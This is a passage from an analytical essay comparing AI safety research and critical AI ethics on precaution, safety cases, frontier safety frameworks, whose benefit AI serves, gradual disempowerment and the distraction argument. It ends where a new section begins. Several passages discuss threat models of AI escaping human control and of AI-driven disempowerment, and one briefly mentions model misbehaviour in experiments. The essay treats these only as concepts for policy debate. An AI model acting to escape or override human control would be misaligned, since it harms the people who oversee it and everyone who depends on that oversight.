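The best-known statement from the safety side is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short consensus paper by 25 researchers that *Science* published in May 2024. The researchers reject the idea that powerful new models are "safe unless proven unsafe". They argue that existing tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but can't reliably show that it lacks one, because the model may behave differently in a slightly different setting or after further training.

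They therefore want developers to present a safety case, a structured argument that identifies the hazards, describes the safeguards and makes claims that others could prove false. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this, and *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six British industries use the method. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, have independent experts check the argument, and hold developers liable for claims that turned out to be false. Bengio and colleagues argue for starting early as a precaution, because "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

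Some later proposals put numbers on the acceptable risk. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) offer an illustrative table in which developers must keep the chance of AI escaping human control, or of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, below 1 in 100,000. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They say the figures don't rank the problems. The figures have no unit of time, unlike the nuclear rule that the paper cites as a model, under which a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years.

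*Taking control* (2023) goes further and proposes prohibiting development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer has evidence of safety. It concedes that AI experts don't know how to provide such evidence, so the rule would amount to a ban until the science improves. The 2023 pause letter relied on similar reasoning. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) is unusual in invoking the precautionary principle by name, as a protection against existential risks where full proof is unlikely.

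Critics of the industry made a very similar demand in the same period. The first strategic priority in a 2023 report by the AI Now Institute is that companies should "affirmatively demonstrate that they are not doing harm", so that the public and regulators don't have to keep discovering harms afterwards. The report compares AI with food and medicine, and with finance, where repeated crises persuaded people that firms should have to show they are limiting the damage they might do. It cautions against relying on outside audits, because they leave the job of finding problems to people who don't control the product.

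AI Now also helped write the Zero Trust AI Governance framework. When the campaign group Accountable Tech announced it, AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that companies release systems "before they're ready, and the public bears the burden". The announcement argued for moving quickly because opaque systems could have enormous effects on society. Critics are thought to leave such arguments from possible harm to the safety field.

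Feminist work on AI is also partly preventive. Klein and D'Ignazio's principles are meant partly to identify and reduce "predictable harms in advance", before anyone releases an unsafe or discriminatory system. Klein and D'Ignazio treat evaluation before release as a basic starting point. They approved of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, because it asked developers to address risks before people use a system.

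### Different evidence, different remedies

The two fields disagree about what should count as a warning. Bengio and colleagues must rely on forecasts of computing power, laboratory results, and theoretical arguments about systems that pursue goals nobody intended, because the worst outcomes they describe have no victims yet. Klein and D'Ignazio rely on the historical record. They call the economic and racial forces behind AI "predictable" because people have observed and lived with them for centuries. If institutions have repeatedly used records against the same groups, that history is reason enough to be suspicious of the next database. Klein and D'Ignazio also accept testimony as evidence. Buolamwini's work, for instance, began when facial recognition software failed on her own face.

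There has never been a machine that can act on its own ideas, so history is a poor guide to one. Tests and forecasts are also limited, because they cover only the dangers somebody thought to include. Most capability tests examine a model apart from the institution that will use it, such as a bank or police force.

The remedies differ as well. Bengio and colleagues want rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can support such rules. Until governments pass them, Bengio and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify what they will do if a model has a particular dangerous capability.

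The AI Now Institute wants some uses of AI banned regardless of test results, and points to the American cities that have prohibited facial recognition. Its clearest example is emotion recognition at work. Its report calls the technology pseudoscience, and adds that employers shouldn't try to infer their workers' inner states for profit, regardless of whether it works. A more accurate product would answer only the first objection, so no safety case could justify allowing it.

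Klein and D'Ignazio propose consent as a new principle for AI. They start from a model used in sex education, in which consent is freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Sexual deepfakes violate this standard, and Klein and D'Ignazio argue that training a model on people's photographs, artwork and posts without their knowledge does too. They acknowledge feminist criticism that this idea of consent is too individual and suggest collective forms, but don't work out how a group would give or withdraw its agreement.

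They also want people to be able to reject AI altogether. D'Ignazio worked with activists across the Americas who record feminicides, the gender-related killings of women and girls. Together they built a classifier to find relevant news reports, but the activists refused to automate the work fully because no general definition fitted every case and they saw recording each death as a way to honour the woman. A limit on acceptable risk would not have led to that decision, because the activists wanted to protect the work itself.

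Consent also matters to some on the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 declaration would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support, which makes collective consent a condition. A feminist principle of consent gives a clear reason to object to imposing a risk of extinction on the world's population, since nobody has asked people whether they accept it.

### The Dutch benefits system and a frontier training run

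In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began using a self-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefits. An official reviewed the applications with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that the officials received no explanation of the scores. The authority could stop a family's payments and reclaim the entire benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell deeply into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

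The model was only one cause. Special fraud teams picked out many of the families by other means, and for years the courts accepted a rule under which parents could lose their entire benefit over a small error.

Suppose a company plans to train a frontier model with far more computing power than it used for its last one. The same four parts apply to both decisions.

| Part | Scoring families for benefit fraud | Training a more powerful model |
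|---|---|---|
| Harm | Ruin for innocent families, many of them migrants or on low incomes | Help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks; loss of control over the model |
| Evidence | Past discrimination in welfare checks; nationality among the inputs; parents' complaints | Tests of earlier models; forecasts from computing power; misbehaviour in experiments |
| Remedy | Remove nationality, compare errors across groups, or stop scoring families | Add safeguards, wait for a safety case, or ban such training |
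| Burden of proof | Parents had to prove their entitlement; precaution would put the burden on the tax authority | Testers usually have to find a danger; precaution would make the company show that the risk is acceptable |

In the Dutch case, critical methods work better. The list of inputs showed nationality, so no forecast was needed to notice it, and parents were complaining years before the government listened. A safety case for the model alone might also have approved a version with nationality removed and equal error rates, and a family could still have lost everything over a problem with a signature. Even the discrimination limit that Wasil and colleagues suggest fits badly, because it concerns an increase in discrimination, and a program that continued an old bias at the same rate would not exceed it.

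Consent would have helped less, because parents who can't afford childcare without the benefit aren't free to refuse the check. A vote wouldn't have protected them either, because politicians had demanded tougher controls in 2013, after journalists exposed a fraud involving Bulgarian claimants, and most voters would never face the risk themselves. Collective consent would have to give special weight to the people most likely to be accused.

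Tests and forecasts are more useful for assessing the training run, since no superintelligence has escaped and there are no victims to consult. But a safety case that covered only catastrophe would leave out harms that occur during training, such as the use of artists' work without permission and the distress of workers who filter violent text.

### What frontier safety frameworks cover

The closest thing to if-then commitments in practice is the frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. These frameworks differ in name and structure, but according to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), they converge on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and loss of control. Most have no trigger for discrimination, so a typical framework would not require a developer to act if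 its model systematically disadvantaged Black people in housing or employment.

Silva identifies two exceptions. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes. A review is a milder remedy than a halt, but these two frameworks show that a developer can cover both kinds of harm in one policy.

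The 2025 study by Omar and colleagues measured discrimination by varying only the description of the patient, and it produced the sort of figure on which a company could set a limit. The main obstacle is that a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a good result in emergency medicine is weak evidence of how the model would handle tenancy applications. Tests for dangerous capabilities have much the same problem, but companies use them anyway. A better defence of the narrow frameworks is that courts can enforce discrimination law after the fact, while no court could remedy an extinction. That is a fair reason to treat the two differently, though the Dutch families waited years for anyone to enforce the law.

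Some safety researchers have their own complaint about these policies. *Taking control* argues that frameworks built around tests for dangerous capabilities put the burden of proof on the wrong side, because they let a company keep scaling up until a danger appears. Under these frameworks, a company can continue after a clean result even if the tests can't rule a danger out.

Anthropic partly met this criticism in May 2025, when it treated uncertainty as a reason for precaution. It had not established that its model Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for helping people make such weapons, but it applied stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. However, Anthropic had written the threshold, run the tests and chosen the safeguards itself, and it released the model on the day it applied them. Regulators and affected communities had no power to overrule these decisions.

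### Does precaution forbid everything?

The most influential objection to the principle comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) argues that the strong version "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating risks forbids them all. For example, if regulators approve a medicine quickly, some patients may suffer unknown side effects, but if they wait, others may die without it.

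In Sunstein's view, the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people consider just some of the risks involved. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, trust nature too much, and worry about whatever dangers come easily to mind. They also ignore how unlikely some of these dangers are and overlook the side effects of regulation.

The objection has merit in both cases above. A halt to frontier training could delay new medicines or defences against cyberattacks. And the Dutch tax authority was, in a sense, taking precautions against fraud. It acted on weak evidence, chose a drastic remedy and made the people it suspected prove their innocence. If precaution can justify both hunting for fraud in this way and banning the practice, it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

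Defenders who retreat to the weak version of the precautionary principle face the objection that it is trivial, since no sensible person demands complete certainty before acting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that officials and companies have often demanded it, citing the lack of final proof to argue against regulation even when there was good evidence of harm.

The strong version of the precautionary principle needs more revision. In a shorter statement for the Cato Institute, Sunstein describes it as applying beyond threats of serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel shows in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that excluding minor or far-fetched risks isn't enough to fix it, because a precaution's side effects may also be serious and plausible enough to count, and then the principle recommends both for and against the precaution.

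Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he divides into two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution does not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that remain. Suppose officials must suspend a procedure if there is some evidence that it ruins innocent people. This rule would have stopped the Dutch fraud checks in their existing form. It would not have ruled out the suspension itself, which would have cost the state some money but bankrupted nobody. Efficiency might then have favoured a milder change, such as continuing to pay families while officials investigated them.

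Precaution is harder to apply to frontier training. Suppose a company must stop an activity if there is a credible argument that it could lead to catastrophe. Someone may argue, just as credibly, that if one careful company stops, a careless rival will build the dangerous system first. The rule then also gives a reason not to stop. A halt that binds every developer avoids this particular problem, but only if governments can enforce it, which we can't determine by philosophical argument.

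Others limit the principle to catastrophes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by Stephen Gardiner, who recommends the option with the least bad worst case, but only if four conditions hold. The probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the other options must have possible outcomes that are unacceptable, and the threats must be realistic. The decision-makers must also care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the guaranteed minimum.

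That last condition is hard to meet in the case of AI. Even Bengio and colleagues think that AI could help to cure diseases and raise living standards, and a person with an incurable disease will care a great deal about a cure. Steel adds that decisions that meet Gardiner's conditions are easy anyway. Limiting precaution to catastrophes would also exclude the Dutch families, whose suffering was severe but nowhere near that scale. Proportionality is more useful to both fields because it applies to the ruin of a single household as well as to the end of civilisation.

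### How small a risk deserves attention?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already poses risks. The philosopher Huw Price thought the editors had forgotten a basic rule of risk management. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues roughly as follows:

1. The more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.
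2. Human extinction would be an enormous disaster.
3. Many leading AI scientists take the risk seriously, and nobody has shown that it is small enough to ignore.
4. Influential institutions therefore shouldn't dismiss it.

Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA's management had aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit on risk taken from commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. The burden of proof is lopsided because wrongly ignoring the risk of extinction could kill everyone, while wrongly worrying about it wastes some effort.

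The first premise is hard to deny, and most of the doubt concerns the third. If tiny probabilities are enough, anyone can demand attention by inventing a terrible enough story, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that we have to rely on the expertise of those giving the warning, and that their estimates for AI are far from tiny. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

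This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument. With it, the case for attention depends more on trusting the estimates than on the claim that a very small chance would be enough. No one can check them against a record of past extinctions, and the experts disagree. Still, anyone rejecting the conclusion would need to be confident that the chance is minute, which is harder in late 2026, when capable agents are in wide use, than it was when the editorial appeared.

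The comparison with aviation is weaker. Airline accident rates are measured per flight, but it's unclear whether the AI limit should apply to each model, each year or the whole future. A limit for each model would allow the total risk to grow with every release. The proposed limits also differ widely, with Wasil and colleagues' limit for loss of control a hundred times as high as Price's.

In terms of the four parts, Price combines an extreme harm and modest evidence with a mild remedy, which is to take the possibility seriously. The argument justifies that remedy, but it doesn't establish that anyone should halt frontier training, which would have large downsides of its own and needs stronger evidence. It also doesn't count against work on present harms, and Price wants a research community that deals with both present and future harms. The same low standard of evidence applies to Kasirzadeh's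 hypothesis that many smaller harms could add up to an irreversible collapse. Someone who thinks a rogue superintelligence deserves study even though it is unlikely can't dismiss that hypothesis merely because it is improbable.

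## Doubts that AI will benefit everyone

Opponents of precaution often point to the benefits that people would lose by waiting. How much this loss matters depends partly on who would receive the benefits. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It promised to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" and said its primary duty was to humanity. Many people in AI safety and in critical AI ethics doubt that AI will benefit everyone, though their reasons only partly overlap.

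### What "benefits all of humanity" can mean

The claim that AI will benefit humanity could mean at least three things. It could mean that AI will raise the total benefit, whoever receives it, or that it will leave each person better off than they would otherwise have been. It could also require that people have a say in what companies build and on what terms.

Suppose ten people have 10 units of wealth each, and one of them owns an AI system. The system earns its owner 60 units and costs each of the other nine 2 units. Total wealth rises from 100 to 142, which counts as a benefit on the first reading. But nine of the ten are worse off, and they would presumably have rejected the change if they could have voted on it.

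The owner could compensate the other nine for their combined loss of 18 units and still be 42 units ahead. Economists treat the possibility of such compensation as a sign that a change is efficient, even if the winner never pays.

| | Before AI | After AI | After AI, with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 10 | 70 | 52 |
| Each of the other nine | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 142 | 142 |
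| Owner's share of the total | 10% | 49% | 37% |

Even with compensation, the nine only get back what they had before, and each one's share of the total falls from 10% to 7%. This may not matter much if wealth buys only comfort, but if it also buys newspapers and influence over laws, the nine have lost influence. They also depend on the owner choosing to keep paying, unless they have the power to force the owner to pay.

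OpenAI's statements mix the three readings. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions abundance and "turbocharging the global economy", which are gains in the total. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wants a future in which "everyone can have an excellent life", and adds that AI laboratories shouldn't make the key decisions alone. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI".

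Altman and Pachocki compare AI with electricity, which reached American homes unevenly in the 1920s but eventually changed ordinary life almost everywhere. Electricity is a fair example of a benefit that spread, but in the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had it, compared with roughly nine in ten urban homes, because power companies saw little profit in running lines to farms. The lines spread after the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives. Farmers shared in the benefit largely because they had political influence, so the second reading may depend in practice on the third.

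Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings. After the company's restructuring, its nonprofit foundation held 26% of the stock and Microsoft held 27%. Those percentages show where most of the profits would go, but they understate the foundation's control, because it kept the right to appoint the company's directors.

### Whom "humanity" stands for

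Some critical scholars distrust the word "humanity" when powerful people use it. They draw heavily on the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, whose *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003) argues that Western thinkers have taken one kind of person, the prosperous Western man, as the model for all people. She calls this figure "Man" and writes that it "overrepresents itself as if it were the human itself".

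Wynter traces the figure through European history. Medieval Europeans defined a proper human being as a Christian. Renaissance humanists replaced this with a rational, political being, and nineteenth-century thinkers with a biological one. Each definition came with an opposite. European colonisers described Indigenous Americans and enslaved Africans as irrational, and later racial theorists described Black people as less evolved. Wynter also credits the new definitions with helping to free science from theology.

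Silva and co-author Serena Oduro apply this to AI safety. Whoever defines human well-being, they argue, also decides whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. Applied to the promise of universal benefit, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who speak for humanity tend to take their own group as the model.
2. They notice what that group gains and discount what others pay.
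3. A small, wealthy group does most of the talking about what AI will do for humanity.
4. Their assurance that everyone will benefit is therefore unreliable, even if they sincerely believe it.

This is like letting the owner in the ten-person example report on how the group is doing. The owner could truthfully say that average wealth had risen from 10 to 14.2 units.

The argument gives reason for suspicion, but it needs evidence about who is harmed. Klein and D'Ignazio point to harms that don't appear in companies' accounts, including environmental damage, worse jobs and closer surveillance of workers. They see a colonial pattern in the outsourcing of low-paid, traumatising data work to poorer countries. In January 2023, for example, Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for an OpenAI contractor.

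Decolonial AI is the branch of critical work that examines such patterns. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac describe how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its methods on elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in richer countries. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, which was pursuing general AI. In *For AI to work for us, it will have to stop pretending* (2026), Kamran asks whose land companies will acquire for data centres and whose knowledge they will take to train their models.

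In these cases, people bear burdens on terms that others set, which is a failure on the third reading. The cases don't show whether a particular worker gains or loses overall, since a badly paid job may still be better than the alternative, and the same worker may one day get a better diagnosis thanks to AI.

Some benefits, however, are common to everyone. The eradication of smallpox protects every child born since, rich or poor, and any number of people can use a scientific discovery without using it up. Some dangers also threaten everyone. When the news programme Democracy Now! asked Max Tegmark about harms such as biometric surveillance, he replied that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva and Oduro quote this as an example of ignoring people outside the dominant group. His reply does dismiss the question, but extinction would also kill everyone whom "Man"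 excludes.

Wynter's argument is compatible with this reply. She wants to secure the well-being of "the human species itself", and according to Diversity Reading List's *The Re-Enchantment of Humanism*, she proposes a new humanism. She objects to a universal claim that covers only some people. A shared danger short of extinction can also have unequal consequences. COVID-19 threatened people everywhere, but rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses.

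### Whose values would an aligned AI serve?

Safety researchers have their own version of the problem, which is that an aligned AI does what somebody wants, and people want different things. If the AI in the example did exactly what its owner asked, it would be perfectly aligned with the owner and nine people would still lose. If researchers succeeded at alignment, the choice of values would matter more, because the system would act effectively on the chosen values.

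Yudkowsky proposed an early answer in 2004, coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. He intended this partly to stop programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else. But nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge under these conditions, and somebody would still have to decide how to idealise those wishes. Wynter might add that knowledge and quick reasoning are the qualities by which "Man" claimed to be superior.

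Developers already face a more ordinary form of this problem. In a common training method, they pay people to compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions to adjust the first. If seven out of ten raters prefer one answer, training favours that answer, and the other three may have had good reasons that the method doesn't record.

Silva and Oduro cite several papers which found that toxicity filters, and in one case alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. This can happen when raters who don't know the dialect mark harmless sentences as offensive. The filter learns to do the same, so a safety measure silences some of the people it should protect.

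Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in 2020 that since people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than try to discover the one true morality. This moves the problem from ethics towards politics, where people have at least some experience of making decisions despite disagreement. It still leaves open who takes part and what happens to those who don't accept the result.

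The main objection to this discussion is that it is premature. If nobody can make a very capable AI follow anyone's values reliably, researchers should solve that problem first, because a system beyond control would serve neither its owner nor anyone else. This is a good reason to fund technical work, but not to postpone the choice of values, because developers already make that choice when they select raters and write instructions for them.

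### What happens when the powerful don't need people

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. If AI can do their jobs, a much smaller group could govern a country or run its economy without anyone else's help. This is why many safety researchers worry that power will become concentrated even if AI stays under human control.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson distinguishes two ways AI could disempower most people. A small group could use AI to seize power in a coup, or wealth and influence could, without anyone planning it, collect among the people who own AI because competition rewards them. He considers a coup more worrying because it would concentrate power more.

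The usual objection to these doubts is that AI companies compete and sell their products to almost anyone. Altman wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". Wide access would help, since a person with a capable assistant can start a business or challenge an official decision. But a company can end a customer's access. And even if competition stops any one company from dominating, AI owners as a group can still gain power over everyone else.

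Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, explain why those owners might stop caring about other people's welfare. They draw on the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals often serve their citizens badly. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to build schools, because educated workers earn more. It loses that reason if oil revenue can replace those taxes. Drago and Laine expect AI that replaces human labour to have a stronger effect of the same kind on governments and companies, because oil runs out and people have to extract it, while AI could keep improving and eventually maintain itself.

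Oil states have fared very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar resource revenues per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences partly to the threat of revolt, which gave some rulers a reason to build a welfare state. Norway, by contrast, did well because it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil.

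The resource curse itself is also in doubt. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner (2021) find substantial evidence against the political version of the theory, which blames resource wealth for a lack of democracy. They trace the apparent pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. This weakens the analogy considerably, though the argument about incentives doesn't depend on it entirely. No oil state has ever been able to do without almost all human work, so the historical record can't show how a government would behave if it could.

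Some people in AI safety object that the intelligence curse is the wrong thing to worry about. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *The Intelligence Curse* argued that uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone, which made it hard to care about jobs. The response was that the essays describe a pressure likely to operate in many futures. It seems sensible to prepare for both dangers, especially since the examples of Oman and Norway suggest that people need to build strong institutions before they lose their bargaining power.

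### Gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse leaves the owners of AI in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even they might lose control, without any AI rebelling or any sudden jump in its abilities. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
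2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work, people lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more efficiently than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one system leads to losses in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use the money to shape laws and public opinion.
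6. People eventually can't command enough resources to direct their future, and perhaps not even enough to survive.

Wages make up about 60% of the United States' GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A person can buy coffee because other people grow, ship and serve it, and because somebody pays her for her own work. If AI did all this work, she would lose her wages and her influence over what the economy produces.

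Competition could drive the change even if few people wanted it. A company that has employees check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to master, which would leave fewer skilled people and make AI harder to do without.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Relative disempowerment resembles the last column of the table, where nobody is poorer but most people's share has shrunk. People could live comfortably on state payments while a growing share of the economy served purposes unrelated to theirs. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing this.

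Davidson mainly objects that the argument overlooks ownership. If people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned money, governments could tax it heavily. Davidson accepts that most people might lose power, but doesn't see why the leaders of the United States, China and the biggest AI companies would let it happen to them when truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

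This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone will lose control, but it offers little comfort to the nine people in the example. Davidson also assumes that AI advisers would protect their owners' interests effectively. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* questions this with an analogy. Monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, and sincere human representatives speak for them. Other people in the city care only about their own growth and security. Even loyal representatives may fail to save the forest when all the important decisions are made in an economy the monkeys can't take part in.

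*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, from a sociological perspective. In these scenarios, each change reinforces the next and people slide towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies have strikes, protest movements and governments that change course. Jedlička therefore expects many more possible futures, including some in which major conflicts begin before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they think is coming.

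Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that the pressures on different institutions would make it hard to sustain. A strike, for instance, is much less effective if the employer can replace the strikers with software. Together, the two arguments suggest that people are likely to resist, and that they have the best chance of securing a share of the benefits and a say over AI while companies and governments still need them.

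### Is general intelligence a good goal?

Up to this point the two fields have a lot in common. Kulveit and colleagues, like critical scholars, trace a danger to institutions and incentives, and both groups worry about who will own AI. The fields disagree more deeply about whether general AI is worth having.

Many safety researchers expect enormous benefits if the world avoids catastrophe. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the size of these benefits as a reason not to halt development forever. Bengio and his co-authors want much stricter rules but still hope for cures and higher living standards. Davidson thinks it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish and incompetent. This is troubling on the third reading of universal benefit, since an AI could look after people well while leaving them no part in its decisions.

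Many critical scholars reject the goal of building general AI as well as the way companies pursue it. Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that nobody should build a system meant to do everything, because engineers can't properly test a system without a defined purpose. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made nearly the same observation about testing when they compared general AI with a toaster, but they concluded that researchers must learn to check what such a system is trying to do.

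Another argument concerns how OpenAI defines its goal. Its charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is very close to the point at which Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to begin. Altman and Pachocki write that they don't want to automate everything, but under the charter's definition, success still depends on how much human work AI can do better. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a relative. This omission matters to feminist critics because women do most of that work.

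In a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues urged researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal". They argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement about what intelligence is and makes choices about values look like technical ones. They preferred more specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal asked whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all.

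Just Security's *Beyond AI Safety Narratives* quotes an alternative proposed by Joana Varon, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Timnit Gebru. They want "small, task-specific AI models" that local groups develop with data people have agreed to share, and worker cooperatives that pay data labellers properly. The article also asks what health and social programmes could do with the money now going into AI.

Small models aren't automatically fairer. The program that mistreated Dutch families and the one that underestimated how ill Black patients were both had narrow purposes. Most of the protection in Varon and her co-authors' proposal would come from community control. General models also have an advantage for people whose needs are too unusual, or whose language has too few speakers, to attract a specialised product.

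Some critics add that general AI won't work as promised. Kamran writes that AI can only recognise patterns and make statistical guesses, so it won't replace people. As a forecast about jobs, this looks weak in late 2026, when AI agents do a great deal of skilled work. She also argues that care and friendship are relationships between people, so a machine could not substitute for them even if it performed the same tasks perfectly.

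The split doesn't exactly match the boundary between the fields. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also argues for narrower AI, and the institute wants to prohibit superintelligence until there is public support and a consensus on safety. Even if those conditions were met, critics who reject general intelligence as a goal would still ask why a society should spend so much on replacing human work when it could spend the money on the people who do it.

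## Whether talk of future catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics who reject general AI as a goal often object to warnings about it too. Their distraction argument is that focusing on existential risk takes attention or resources away from the harms AI is already causing. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticised relied on this argument. Buolamwini made a more specific version of it in October 2023, when she said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones redirects money and legislators' attention. This is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could settle it, but both sides offered very little at first.

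### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from opinion pieces, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate the public discussion of AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
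- AI companies steer the discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their proposed laws on AI that may exist one day.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt both effects. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives influenced policy debates long before AI became a worry, and in industries such as tobacco they usually played down the risks. Companies also have commercial reasons to care about current harms. When Google's image generator produced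 biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline.

Their main objection to the second premise is that attention isn't a fixed quantity. A politician who starts worrying about AI and bioweapons may become more willing to regulate AI in general. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from a training dataset might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

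Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and so has a stake in the answer. The objections still have to be judged on their merits.

Some of these arguments are hasty. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that existential risk talk increased investment, but Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI and helped DeepMind get funding. If Altman was right, the warnings helped to build the industry. The claim that companies steer discussion towards the future is also hasty, because some steer it towards the present, and an AI company may find either subject convenient. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used the distraction argument in 2023 when he warned that speculation was crowding out current problems.

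Not all of their policy examples have lasted. They cited President Biden's executive order on AI as proof that leaders were still dealing with bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. IoT World Today reported that President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 as one of dozens of rescissions. The order had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, so its revocation alone doesn't prove the critics right.

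The Californian example has held up better. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and SB 243, which makes operators of companion chatbots prepare for users who talk about suicide. Evidently the state could legislate on both present and future harms. But Newsom also vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, and a critic could fairly ask why.

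### What exactly might be distracted?

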